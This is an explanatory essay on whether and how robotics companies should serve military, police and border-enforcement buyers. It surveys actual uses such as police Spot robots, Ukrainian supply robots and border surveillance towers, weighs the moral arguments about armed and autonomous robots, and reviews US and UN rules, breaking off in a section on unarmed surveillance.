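# Military, surveillance and border-enforcement uses of robots: how robotics companies decide whether to serve them

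## Robots, buyers and what they ask for

Armies, police forces and border agencies buy robots to look into dangerous places, move supplies, watch stretches of ground and, in war, attack. Weapons makers design some of these robots for combat. Many of the others are general-purpose robots, mobile machines sold for many different jobs, most of them civilian. The best known is Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics. Most of Spot's customers are manufacturers, utilities and other industrial firms, but *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) also lists the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Italy's national police and dozens of North American police units as users.

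A product with both civilian and military uses is usually called dual-use. Its maker has to decide which customers to serve, for which jobs and on what conditions. A rifle maker made that decision when it chose its business, but a firm that started with factory inspection may not face it until a police department orders the same robot the firm already ships to power stations.

Government demand for robots predates Spot. Police bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and the practice spread in the early 2000s, according to Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University whom Kelly interviewed. Armies did even more to shape legged robots. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a 2026 review by Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, traces BigDog and LS3, two Boston Dynamics machines of the late 2000s, to the wish for a "robotic mule" that could carry soldiers'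 loads over rough ground. The company's humanoid, Atlas, grew out of work on testing chemical-resistant military gear. The review still rates military work as one of the clearest routes to market for legged robots, because armies badly want machines that can cross difficult terrain. Companies that build legged robots can therefore expect military customers to approach them eventually.

### The machines

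The simplest type is the wheeled or tracked unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a cart or miniature tank with cameras and a radio. It stays upright when it stops, and a mechanic can understand most of it. It has trouble with stairs and rubble.

A quadruped, or robot dog, walks on four legs, so it can step over obstacles and climb stairs, and it needs only a small patch of ground to stand on. Boston Dynamics' Spot weighs about 75 pounds. With the equipment in the company's police package, it weighs 111 pounds (50.5 kg), walks at up to 1.6 metres per second and can climb steps 30 centimetres high, according to the 2023 brochure *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit*. Larger quadrupeds can carry up to 180 kg.

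Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, usually with two legs and two arms. Buildings suit that shape, and the arms can reach and handle things across a large space. But a two-legged machine has to balance actively all the time, which makes walking and handling objects harder, especially on rough ground. Most humanoids come from China. *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026) cites an industry report that puts Chinese shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total.

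Drones fly fast and can see a long way, but most stay up only briefly and have difficulty handling objects in the air. (Ukrainian reports also use "ground drone" for a UGV.) Border agencies also buy autonomous surveillance towers, which belong with these robots even though they don't move. The Marshall Project (2026) describes one in Texas as a shiny pole rising perhaps 30 feet from a hilltop, with long-range video and thermal and infrared sensors. Software analyses what the sensors pick up.

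The equipment mounted on a robot, called its payload, determines much of what the robot is used for. Boston Dynamics' police package consists of its Spot robot, an arm that opens doors and lifts up to 11 kg, a camera with 30-fold optical zoom and thermal imaging, a radio kit and a year of repair service. Other firms sell chemical, biological and radiological sensors that fit Spot, and some build whole products on it. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described a field assessment in El Paso, Texas, of Cerberus, a robot that the company RADēCO builds on Spot. The DHS release, which Newsroom America published as *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), mentions tactical teams deep inside buildings and bomb technicians as likely users.

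Teleoperation is remote control of a robot by a person. Autonomy is the machine's ability to choose its own actions, and it comes in layers. In a legged robot, the lowest layers never involve a person. In the usual arrangement, as Frey and colleagues describe it, motor controllers adjust the joints about 200 to 1,000 times a second, and a walking controller above them picks foot positions and keeps balance 50 to 200 times a second. Slower software maps the surroundings and plans a route. Engineers now train most walking controllers in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out movements over thousands of simulated hours and adjusts towards those that earn a reward. An officer with a tablet steers Spot towards a staircase, and the controller moves its legs.

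The higher layers of autonomy are the contested ones. They include choosing where to go, identifying a person as suspicious and, in an autonomous weapon system, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once someone has activated the weapon. Buyers can ask for more of these layers over time, and war pushes them to. Radio signals carry badly underground and an enemy can jam them, so Frey and colleagues conclude that legged robots in tunnels and in combat need advanced autonomy with no person in the control loop. A company that agrees to sell an army a remote-controlled machine should expect a later request for one that relies less on remote control.

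### What police forces ask for

Police use of Spot is the best-documented case of a general-purpose robot in government hands. Boston Dynamics told Kelly in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) in the United States and Canada were using it, and that roughly 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide. Even if each team had two, that would be about 120 robots, or 6 percent of the total. The share is probably rising, because the company's head of policy, Brendan Schulman, said that interest from law enforcement had surged over the previous two years.

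Spot starts at around $100,000, but police departments have paid more. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons, mostly from state grants. Seattle's cost $360,000, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). A federal emergency-management grant covered the purchase, and the department already plans to get a second. Frey and colleagues give a lower range, $30,000 to $90,000, for walking-only quadrupeds of this class, including Spot and the B2 from the Chinese maker Unitree. Payloads, radios and service probably explain most of the gap, so a police order is worth several times the price of the robot alone.

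The jobs range from uncontroversial to uncomfortable. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) reports that Seattle's robot will help with explosive devices. In 2024 a Spot helped assess a chemical waste accident at a middle school in North Andover, Massachusetts. In 2022, in St. Petersburg, Florida, one approached a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, so that officers could watch him and see whether he was armed. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, also in 2024, police sent a Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, then used tear gas and arrested him. "The suspect was stunned," the robot's operator, trooper John Ragosa, told Kelly. Although it carried no weapon, the robot in Hyannis was part of the force that police used on a person, and not just a sensor as in North Andover.

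Chinese cities have gone further in putting robots on ordinary streets. In the *Global Times* article *From the stage to the shop floor*, Tao and Zhang (2026) describe a wall of live feeds at a Beijing trade fair, one showing a robot in traffic-police uniform at an intersection and another a robot on patrol. The newspaper is state press and was covering an industry showcase, so the feeds are good evidence that such robots exist but weak evidence of how useful they are.

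### What armies ask for

Ukraine has the largest documented use of ground robots in war. Its forces use them to deliver ammunition, food and water and to evacuate the wounded. They completed 31,769 of these missions in November 2026, a monthly record, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry data in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The total since January was 203,019.

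The growth is due to small attack drones. Russian first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, have made a belt of land near the front too dangerous for trucks and ambulances. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a UGV company or battalion. The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. The others include strikes, reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, and launching drones.

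Ground robots are still rarely used to attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault carried out entirely by machines, which Russian drones defeated. Axe expects further attempts because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Elsewhere, the planning is more advanced than the hardware. Chinese military researchers have modelled humanoids as part of an urban assault force and as infiltrators behind enemy lines, according to The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026).

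Most of Ukraine's machines are wheeled or tracked vehicles for front-line use, but the supply runs suggest that these figures are relevant to makers of factory robots too. A cart that carries water up to a trench does what a warehouse cart does, and it needs no weapon to be of great military value. A company whose only rule is "no weapons" hasn't addressed supply, which is the job that Ukraine's robots do most.

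### What border agencies ask for

Border agencies mostly want surveillance equipment. *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026) reports that the United States has 830 surveillance towers along its borders and that DHS plans to have 2,300 by 2034, at a cost of $1 billion. Gullo writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the programme, but the numbers come from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. Other totals are much higher. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2026) reports that a 2025 law directed $6 billion towards towers with AI, and that General Dynamics' IT division and two partners hold a 14-year tower contract worth up to $1.8 billion. These figures must count different things, but by any of them the market is far larger than the one for police quadrupeds.

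US Border Patrol may next buy drones that would wait in docking stations, take off within five minutes of an alert from a tower or sensor (the goal is three), and find and follow "items of interest", a term that covers vehicles, suspected contraband and people. It published procurement records for them on 6 November 2026. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, notes that the agency is still researching the market and has not decided to buy.

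General-purpose robots have reached the border in smaller numbers. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave notice of a $1 million to $2 million purchase of Spot robots, according to *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026). *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that the agency has a contract to use the robots in hazardous places such as tunnels under the southwest border.

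China's humanoids at the Vietnamese border have drawn more attention, but the reports differ somewhat. TechRadar's *UBTech strikes deal with China to assist at border crossings* describes a $37 million contract under which the duties of UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid include patrol support, guidance for travellers and logistics. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych*, wrote in July that the robots had gone into service at a busy crossing in the Guangxi region. But KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* describes what looks like the same deal, worth 264 million yuan in the border city of Fangchenggang, as an order for a humanoid data-collection and testing centre and an AI education project. The purchase is well documented, but it is less clear how much border work the robots do, and much of the money seems to have been spent on training them.

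The table sorts these requests by buyer and job, with one example for each pairing. An agency may still have made a request where the table shows a dash.

| Job | Army | Police | Border agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal | Ukrainian ground robots clear mines, per Farrell | Seattle's bomb squad unveils a Spot, November 2026, per KIRO 7 | – |
| Carrying supplies | Ukrainian robots complete 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, per UNITED24 Media | – | Walker S2 humanoids get logistics duties at a China–Vietnam crossing, per TechRadar |
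| Inspection | – | Spot helps assess a chemical accident at a Massachusetts school, 2024, per Kelly | ICE contracts for Spot to search tunnels, 2026, per Terpstra |
| Reconnaissance | Ukrainian ground robots scout, per Farrell | Spot checks whether a kidnapping suspect is armed, Florida, 2022, per Kelly | US Border Patrol explores drones that launch on an alert, November 2026, per Rahman |
| Patrol and watch | – | A robot in police uniform stands at a Chinese intersection, August 2026, per Tao and Zhang | 830 towers stand along US borders, 2026, per Gullo |
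| Crowd or suspect contact | – | Spot corners a hostage-taker, Massachusetts, 2024, per Kelly | Walker S2 humanoids get the job of guiding travellers, per TechRadar |
| Attack | 28 armed robots assault Russian positions, 2026, per Axe | – | – |

Spot fills five of the fourteen occupied cells. It was the same robot at the school in North Andover and at the standoff in Hyannis, and only the payload and the operator's instructions could differ. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to set limits based on the product. It has to set them by customer or by use, and it learns about uses mostly from what customers choose to tell it.

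### How well the machines work

Endurance is the most obvious limit. Boston Dynamics says Spot runs for 90 minutes on average and takes an hour to recharge. Ragosa reports about the same running time in police work, and compares it favourably with the 20 to 30 minutes he gets from drones. At top speed, a Spot would cover a little under nine kilometres in 90 minutes, and it covers less on a real mission with stops and stairs. For walking quadrupeds in general, Frey and colleagues give running times of 90 minutes to six hours and ranges of 4 to 20 kilometres. That is plenty for a building but not much for a stretch of desert border, which is one reason border agencies spend money on towers.

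Falls are harder to quantify because public counts are scarce. Engineers expect robots to fall and train them to get up again as a separate skill. Frey and colleagues say that quadrupeds now walk reliably in many environments, especially where the shape of the ground is known. They also list remaining failures and conditions that are hard to simulate, such as feet tangling in vegetation and ground giving way underfoot. No one can yet certify that a learned walking controller is safe in the way an engineer certifies a bridge. Soft ground is also a problem for wheeled robots. A November 2026 photograph from the Donetsk region, published by UNITED24 Media, shows Ukrainian soldiers helping a ground robot that had driven onto sand while being used to keep soldiers off the road.

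The Ukrainian mission counts need some care for the same reason. Units log each successful mission in the army's battlefield software and earn points that buy more equipment. Specialists from a government technology cluster check the entries, which guards against made-up missions, but the total leaves out robots that never arrive. Losses are evidently heavy on both sides. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026), while the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally for the whole period since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November. Since one year's count cannot exceed a total that includes it, either the two offices count different things (a hit is not always a loss) or one of them is wrong. The numbers do support the view that both armies treat these machines as expendable, which a police department with one $360,000 Spot cannot do.

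Trials have exposed problems that sales brochures tend to leave out. BigDog ran on hydraulics, and Frey and colleagues list noise and oil leaks among the reasons robot makers switched from hydraulic legs to electric motors. An earlier generation of humanoids did so badly in a disaster-response contest run by a US military research agency that researchers shifted towards quadrupeds. Humanoids have improved since, but they still perform much worse than their videos suggest. At a training centre in Liuzhou, also in Guangxi, a novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement out of a robot, and an experienced one 50, according to a Reuters investigation, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics start-up, called much of what the public sees "dancing disguised as working". These limits are a reason to doubt claims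 that humanoids will soon guard borders.

Surveillance towers have the most serious record, because people have died near them without being detected. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), a 15-month investigation for MIT Technology Review, opens with the death of José Morales Bernal, 31, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024 and walked through the desert within range of three towers. According to Newsroom America's summary, the investigation traced undetected deaths near the towers to broken equipment, failed algorithms and alerts that nobody acted on. An earlier internal memo had described inefficiencies in older towers, and when it leaked, an official blamed outdated equipment and outstanding repairs. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, now tests suppliers before it lets them build, and FedScoop reports that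 four have passed its autonomy test. Passing the test does not ensure that anyone responds to alerts.

Each of these machines needs people. Spot can run a planned inspection route alone, but in a police operation it relies on someone like Ragosa to make the decisions. Towers are meant to free agents from watching screens, yet CBP is still trying to recruit and keep more of the specialists who monitor its surveillance systems, and GAO noted in August 2026 that the agency had no update on its hiring plan. The need for people affects the moral questions as well as the budget. As long as an operator decides what the robot does, misuse is usually somebody's choice, and a manufacturer can ask in advance who will make those decisions and what rules will bind them.

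### Three answers

A company with one of these requests on its desk can refuse, accept every lawful use, or accept with limits.

A company may refuse to sell to a whole class of buyer, such as border agencies, or it may sell to anyone but rule out certain jobs, such as attack. Refusing by buyer is easier to apply, because a salesperson can see the customer's name on the order. However, it also excludes bomb technicians who work for a refused agency. Ruling out jobs is fairer to buyers with good uses, but it requires the company to find out how its robots are used after delivery.

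A robotics company that accepts every lawful use leaves legislatures, courts and the buyer's own superiors to set the limits. This is a reasonable position, because voters can remove a government but not a robotics company. It works best where the law sets clear limits, and the law often sets few on police robots. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at EFF, told Kelly that states, and ideally Congress, should set basic rules for surveillance uses, but that EFF doesn't expect this to happen soon.

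Accepting with limits means selling the robot on conditions. These may be written into the terms of sale, the manufacturer's contract for the robot and its software, or into a use policy, the buyer's written rules for its own staff. Boston Dynamics does this with police, and requires public-safety customers to set out how they will use Spot before it ships one. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sees value in police robots for situations "specified in writing in advance", which is close to what the company asks for. Lipton doubts that such promises mean much, and says the public cannot rely on the goodwill of a particular company. The robot that DHS tried in El Paso was a RADēCO product with Spot underneath, so any condition Boston Dynamics sets for its customers has to reach the operator through a second company.

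## Moral arguments about armed robots

Several leading robotics companies have promised not to arm their robots, while a few newer firms were founded to build armed ones. *Killer robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post report (Duncan, 2026), describes one company of each kind. Ryan Gariepy founded the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics in 2009, and in 2014 he made it the first robotics company to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons. Sankaet Pathak launched the American firm Foundation in 2024 to build humanoids that carry weapons. Foundation says it has a $24 million contract with the Pentagon, and in May 2026 it released footage of its Phantom robot carefully loading a mortar.

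Philosophers, lawyers and engineers worked out most of the arguments on both sides between 2004 and 2013, before robot dogs went on sale. Some of these arguments apply to any armed robot, including one that a soldier steers and fires from a distance, while others apply only to autonomous weapon systems, which pick their own targets. People often call both kinds "killer robots" in public debate, which makes it hard to tell what a company's promise covers.

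### The case for arming robots

The simplest argument for armed robots is that an army should not endanger its own soldiers when it can do the same justified job without endangering them. A robot can do some of the most dangerous jobs, such as going first into a building where a gunman may be waiting, so the army should send the robot. A company that can supply one therefore has a good reason to do so. Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, made roughly this argument in a 2010 paper on drones and concluded that armies sometimes have a duty to use them. Mike LeBlanc, a Foundation co-founder who spent 14 years in the Marine Corps, speaks of "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*.

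The moral case for using robots to protect soldiers depends heavily on the war being justified. In an unjust war, the robot protects the people who are doing wrong, and a company rarely knows which wars its customer will fight after delivery. The argument also supports unarmed robots at least as well as armed ones, so a company can accept it fully and still sell only cargo carriers. Most Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies, so most of the soldiers they keep alive are probably drivers and porters.

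Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that armed robots will kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do if engineers can make them follow the law of war reliably. In that case, he argued, an army that cares about civilians should use them. A soldier who cannot tell whether someone in a doorway has a gun may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait, move closer or let someone shoot at it. It also feels no anger about a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed software called an "ethical governor" that would sit between the targeting system and the gun and block any shot that broke the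 rules.

Fear is only one reason soldiers shoot the wrong people. Often they don't know who is in the doorway, and being unafraid doesn't help with that. A robot that waits but still can't tell a rifle from a spade has gained only a few seconds. An army that is running short of robots can also change the settings that make them hold fire. Arkin accepted much of this, and later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet the legal standard. His point about fear is also weaker as a defence of autonomy than it looks, because someone operating a robot from several kilometres away is in no danger either. That person can also wait before firing, but may still act out of anger.

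Pathak relies mainly on deterrence. He argues that governments are less likely to attack a country if they expect to lose, and that armed robots add fighting strength without adding recruits. A peaceful country that has them will therefore face fewer attacks, and fewer people will die on either side. "You get there in my opinion by being strong," he told Duncan.

Deterrence with armed robots works best if the other side does not deploy them too. If both sides have robots that can fire faster than officers can confer, a software error could start a battle that nobody ordered. That danger comes from autonomy and speed, so a remotely operated gun on a defensive line strengthens a country without adding much of it. Deterrence is therefore a decent reason to arm a state that has a dangerous neighbour, but it does little to justify letting software decide when to fire.

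Pathak also argues that American companies should build armed robots because China and Russia will build them regardless, and an army that faces armed robots without having any will lose more of its people. The premise about Russia looks sound, but the claim that "no one else shares" American companies' reluctance does not. More than 100 states have pushed for a new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Pathak's conclusion also concerns what a country needs, and a country can get armed robots without every robotics firm in it making them, so the effect of one firm's refusal depends on who else would fill the order.

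### The case against

Critics of armed robots, autonomous or not, worry that they make wars easier to start. Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will mind. Robots remove much of that deterrent, so leaders who have them will, critics argue, start more wars, including some they should not. The best evidence is the roughly 400 drone strikes the United States carried out in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. The two countries were not at war, and it is hard to imagine American infantry doing the same job for 14 years.

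Defenders answer that helmets and long-range artillery also make war less deadly for the side that has them, and nobody wants to take soldiers' helmets away. That reply has some force, but a helmet reduces deaths only a little, while a force with nobody in it could bring its side's deaths close to zero. A better reply is that the objection that robots make it easier to go to war depends on the customer. Ukraine did not choose its war, and selling it robots cannot make an invasion that has already happened more likely. The worry applies most to sales to powers that fight abroad by choice.

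Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, started from the idea that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control. Neither the makers nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully foresee what it will do, so nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm it does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons that choose their own targets in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He argued that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be answerable for each death. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned the army about the machine's limits. The commander sent the machine but did not control whom it would pick, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons because nobody can answer for the deaths.

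Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, disagrees. He told Duncan that the last point of human responsibility moves, but that "human responsibility never goes away". A commander who orders artillery fire does not choose each person it kills, and the law can still punish him for firing recklessly. This works as law, but it helps less in the case that worried Sparrow, where the commander followed every procedure and the software did something that no test had shown. The army must then either punish someone who could not have prevented the death or punish nobody. Armies already face this problem when a shell is faulty. It could happen more often with a learning system, and the victim's family would have good reason to question the company that wrote the software.

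Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, argued in 2012 that an autonomous killing wrongs the person killed, even where a careful soldier would have fired at the same man. In his view, killing is legitimate only if a human being has considered whether this person's death is justified, and software that matches sensor readings to a target profile does not consider this. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised the same concern in a 2013 report and asked states to stop testing, producing and transferring such weapons until they had agreed on rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2026, "Some decisions must remain forever human." The idea has conservative supporters too. Camosy (2026) argues in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, that letting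 machines kill with no person involved betrays our civilisation's principles.

Older weapons, though, already kill without anyone considering the victim. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and gunners who shell a tree line never see the people in it. Civilians would probably prefer the weapon that made fewer mistakes. Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that somebody did decide to shell the tree line, and that most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though they did so largely because mines go on killing civilians for years. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether it matters how a decision was made when the result is the same. A company therefore can't meet this objection with better engineering.

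Gariepy's objection is more practical. The law of war requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, but recognition software fails in ways that its makers did not expect, and in a weapon such a failure can kill someone. Gariepy argues that nobody should connect the software to a gun until the failures are rare and well understood. To make the point, Gariepy asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email. The AI company Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for refusing to let its model power fully autonomous weapons. Legged robots are getting better at sensing the shape of the ground, but Frey and colleagues say that they still lack an understanding of what the things around them are.

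The fair comparison for armed robots is with soldiers, who also make mistakes. An American official told the UN talks in 2026 that human judgement in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant". Machines already do better than people in narrow settings. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship-mounted cannon, shoots at incoming missiles faster than a crew could. But missiles over open sea are much easier to recognise than people in a village, and every copy of a robot shares its flaws. Outsiders also struggle to make the comparison, because the Defense Department has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomy policy to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Even so, the objection that the technology isn't ready weakens faster than the others, so a company that refuses only on that ground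 should expect the customer to ask again next year.

### One mission, with and without an operator

Suppose an army is retaking a village and sends an armed four-legged robot into a cellar. Two people are hiding there, an enemy soldier who has put down his rifle and a farmer holding a black torch.

Someone teleoperating an armed robot from a vehicle a kilometre away might mistake a farmer's torch for a pistol because the robot's video is dark and grainy, then shoot and kill the farmer.

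With an autonomous weapon, a lieutenant instructs the robot to attack armed people in the building and sends it down the steps. The walls cut the radio link. The software classifies the torch as a pistol and fires, and the farmer dies in this case too.

| Objection | The operator fires | The robot selects and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for war | Applies: no soldier had to enter the cellar | Applies more strongly: one lieutenant can send dozens of robots |
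| Responsibility gap | Mostly absent: the operator chose to fire | Applies: nobody chose to shoot the farmer |
| Dignity | Weak: a person looked at him, if only on a screen | Applies in full |
| Unreliability | Applies to the radio, the video and the operator's eyes | Applies to the recognition software |

The law of war forbids attacks on someone who has clearly surrendered. The operator of a remote-controlled robot can ask an enemy soldier through a loudspeaker whether he gives up, and can wait for the answer, since only the robot is at risk. An autonomous robot has to recognise surrender from the soldier's posture in the dark, possibly while he is still deciding.

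An armed robot that needs a person's approval to fire can differ little from one that fires on its own. If software draws a red box around a farmer and gives the operator two seconds to confirm, a person formally fires, but nobody has really considered whether to shoot the farmer, and the blame falls on someone who did little more than approve a suggestion. How much the approval matters depends on how much time the operator has and how much she can see. A software update can change both after the robot is sold.

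A company that rules out autonomous weapons but allows remotely operated ones answers the objections about responsibility and dignity, provided that operators have enough time to decide. It does not answer the objections that armed robots make it easier to go to war, or that bad video and jammed radios can mislead operators or cut them off. Ruling out all weapons answers these too, but the company then gives up any help its armed robots could have given soldiers sent into cellars.

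### Armed police robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a robot to kill a man who had shot dead five police officers and injured nine other people. He had taken cover in a college building. When negotiations failed, police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall near him and set off the charge. Har and Lauer (2022) recall in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* that this was the first time American police had killed a suspect in this way. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

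The robot was designed to keep people away from bombs, and its maker had not sold it as a weapon. Because it was remotely controlled, no rule against autonomous weapons would have applied to it. The argument for using it was the one made about soldiers, applied to police. The man was still dangerous, and officers who rushed him might have died.

A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and get public approval for its use. On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and they had no alternative. A week later, after protests, the board barred the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The police had asked for a power to use only in rare emergencies, but critics feared its use would spread. Michael White, a criminologist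 at Arizona State University, gave Har and Lauer some reason to doubt that it would. He said companies had offered police facial recognition for body cameras and mines adapted for ending sieges, and departments didn't want them.

Much of the moral case for armed robots in war does not carry over to policing, because the law of war does not apply there. In war, a soldier may attack enemy fighters simply for being enemy fighters, even when they are asleep or retreating. He may also cause some civilian deaths, if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage he expects. For police, everyone they meet is a civilian with a right to life, including a man who has just committed murder. United Nations principles from 1990 allow police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, and American courts ask whether the force was reasonable given the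 threat at that moment. The law is looser for police on tear gas, which they used at the Hyannis standoff and which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare.

This reverses Arkin's argument. Officers usually justify a shooting by the danger to themselves. Sending a robot instead removes most of that danger, and with it much of the legal reason for killing anyone. The suspect may still threaten someone else within reach, such as a hostage, but an explosive charge is a poor tool for saving a hostage. Police in Dallas could have kept waiting, although they judged that doing so would put more officers at risk. Police in Hyannis used an unarmed Spot and tear gas, and the standoff ended with an arrest. The cases were not alike, but a robotics company can reasonably apply a stricter rule on weapons to police than to armies. Border agencies normally belong with the police here,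 since they too enforce the law on civilians.

### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which President Trump has ordered revised. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms that people operate remotely, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they reach the troops. The exemptions include human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks, and remotely operated armed robots that have no mode in which they pick their own targets. The 2012 version already required that such a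 robot not select new targets by itself if it lost its radio link.

The directive bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out. It also leaves key terms open. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The word "appropriate" is also vague, so a supplier that promises "appropriate human judgment" has promised very little until it specifies how much judgment and whose.

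On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, with a deadline of about 3 September according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Over the summer, Tan and Duncan both described the rewrite as unfinished, so a company negotiating a sale now should ask which text is in force. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against an update that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His six questions were mostly about harm to America's own side. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw permission for American bases. A buyer unmoved by arguments about dignity might still accept limits for these reasons.

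Congress has been less restrictive than Gallego would like. When the Senate Armed Services Committee debated the annual defence bill, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed strict limits on autonomous weapons, and the committee rejected the strictest of them. The text it approved, which the Arms Control Association covered in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would direct the Defense Department to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. The text has no legal force unless Congress passes it and the president signs it. Even then, making commanders responsible would only partly answer Sparrow's argument, because it settles who is to blame without giving commanders any more control.

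International law offers companies even less guidance. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, and Bot Mutiny reports that an overwhelming majority favoured a mandate for one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and the accord may not be legally binding.

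Accounts differ slightly on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny's summary focuses on Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. The half-empty view seems closer to the truth, because this was the 14th year of talks and states can still spend two more years on them without agreeing to anything binding.

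Under existing law, an army that uses a robot to attack civilians commits a war crime, even if there is no treaty about robots. But almost all of the existing rules are addressed to governments. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an annotated online copy of the Pentagon directive, notes that this is true of the directive. An American company may build an autonomous armed humanoid at its own expense, and the Pentagon's senior review begins only when the department wants to develop or field it. Another company may refuse to put weapons on any of its products. The directive also doesn't cover what the maker of a factory robot should do when a customer bolts a rifle to one.

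## Moral questions about unarmed robots in surveillance, policing and border enforcement

Residents of New York and Honolulu objected to the police robot Spot even though both cities told their police not to put weapons on it. They complained about its cameras, its price and the people police chose to use it on.

A rule against weapons covers only some of the ways a robot can affect people. An unarmed robot can film someone, frighten them or lead officers to them. It can also injure them by accident. Boston Dynamics' user guide warns that Spot's joints can break or amputate fingers. It can also be unclear whether a robot is unarmed. Kelly reports that ICE, besides ordering Spots, paid around $78,000 for a robot from the Canadian firm Icor that can release smoke bombs, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that robot is armed. A company that has promised never to arm its robots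 therefore still has to decide most questions about working with police and border agencies.

### Watching people without suspicion

Police have always been able to follow someone around a city, but doing it for a week takes a team of officers, so they mostly do it to people they have reason to suspect. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because long surveillance was difficult and expensive. Cheap cameras remove that protection even if the law stays the same.

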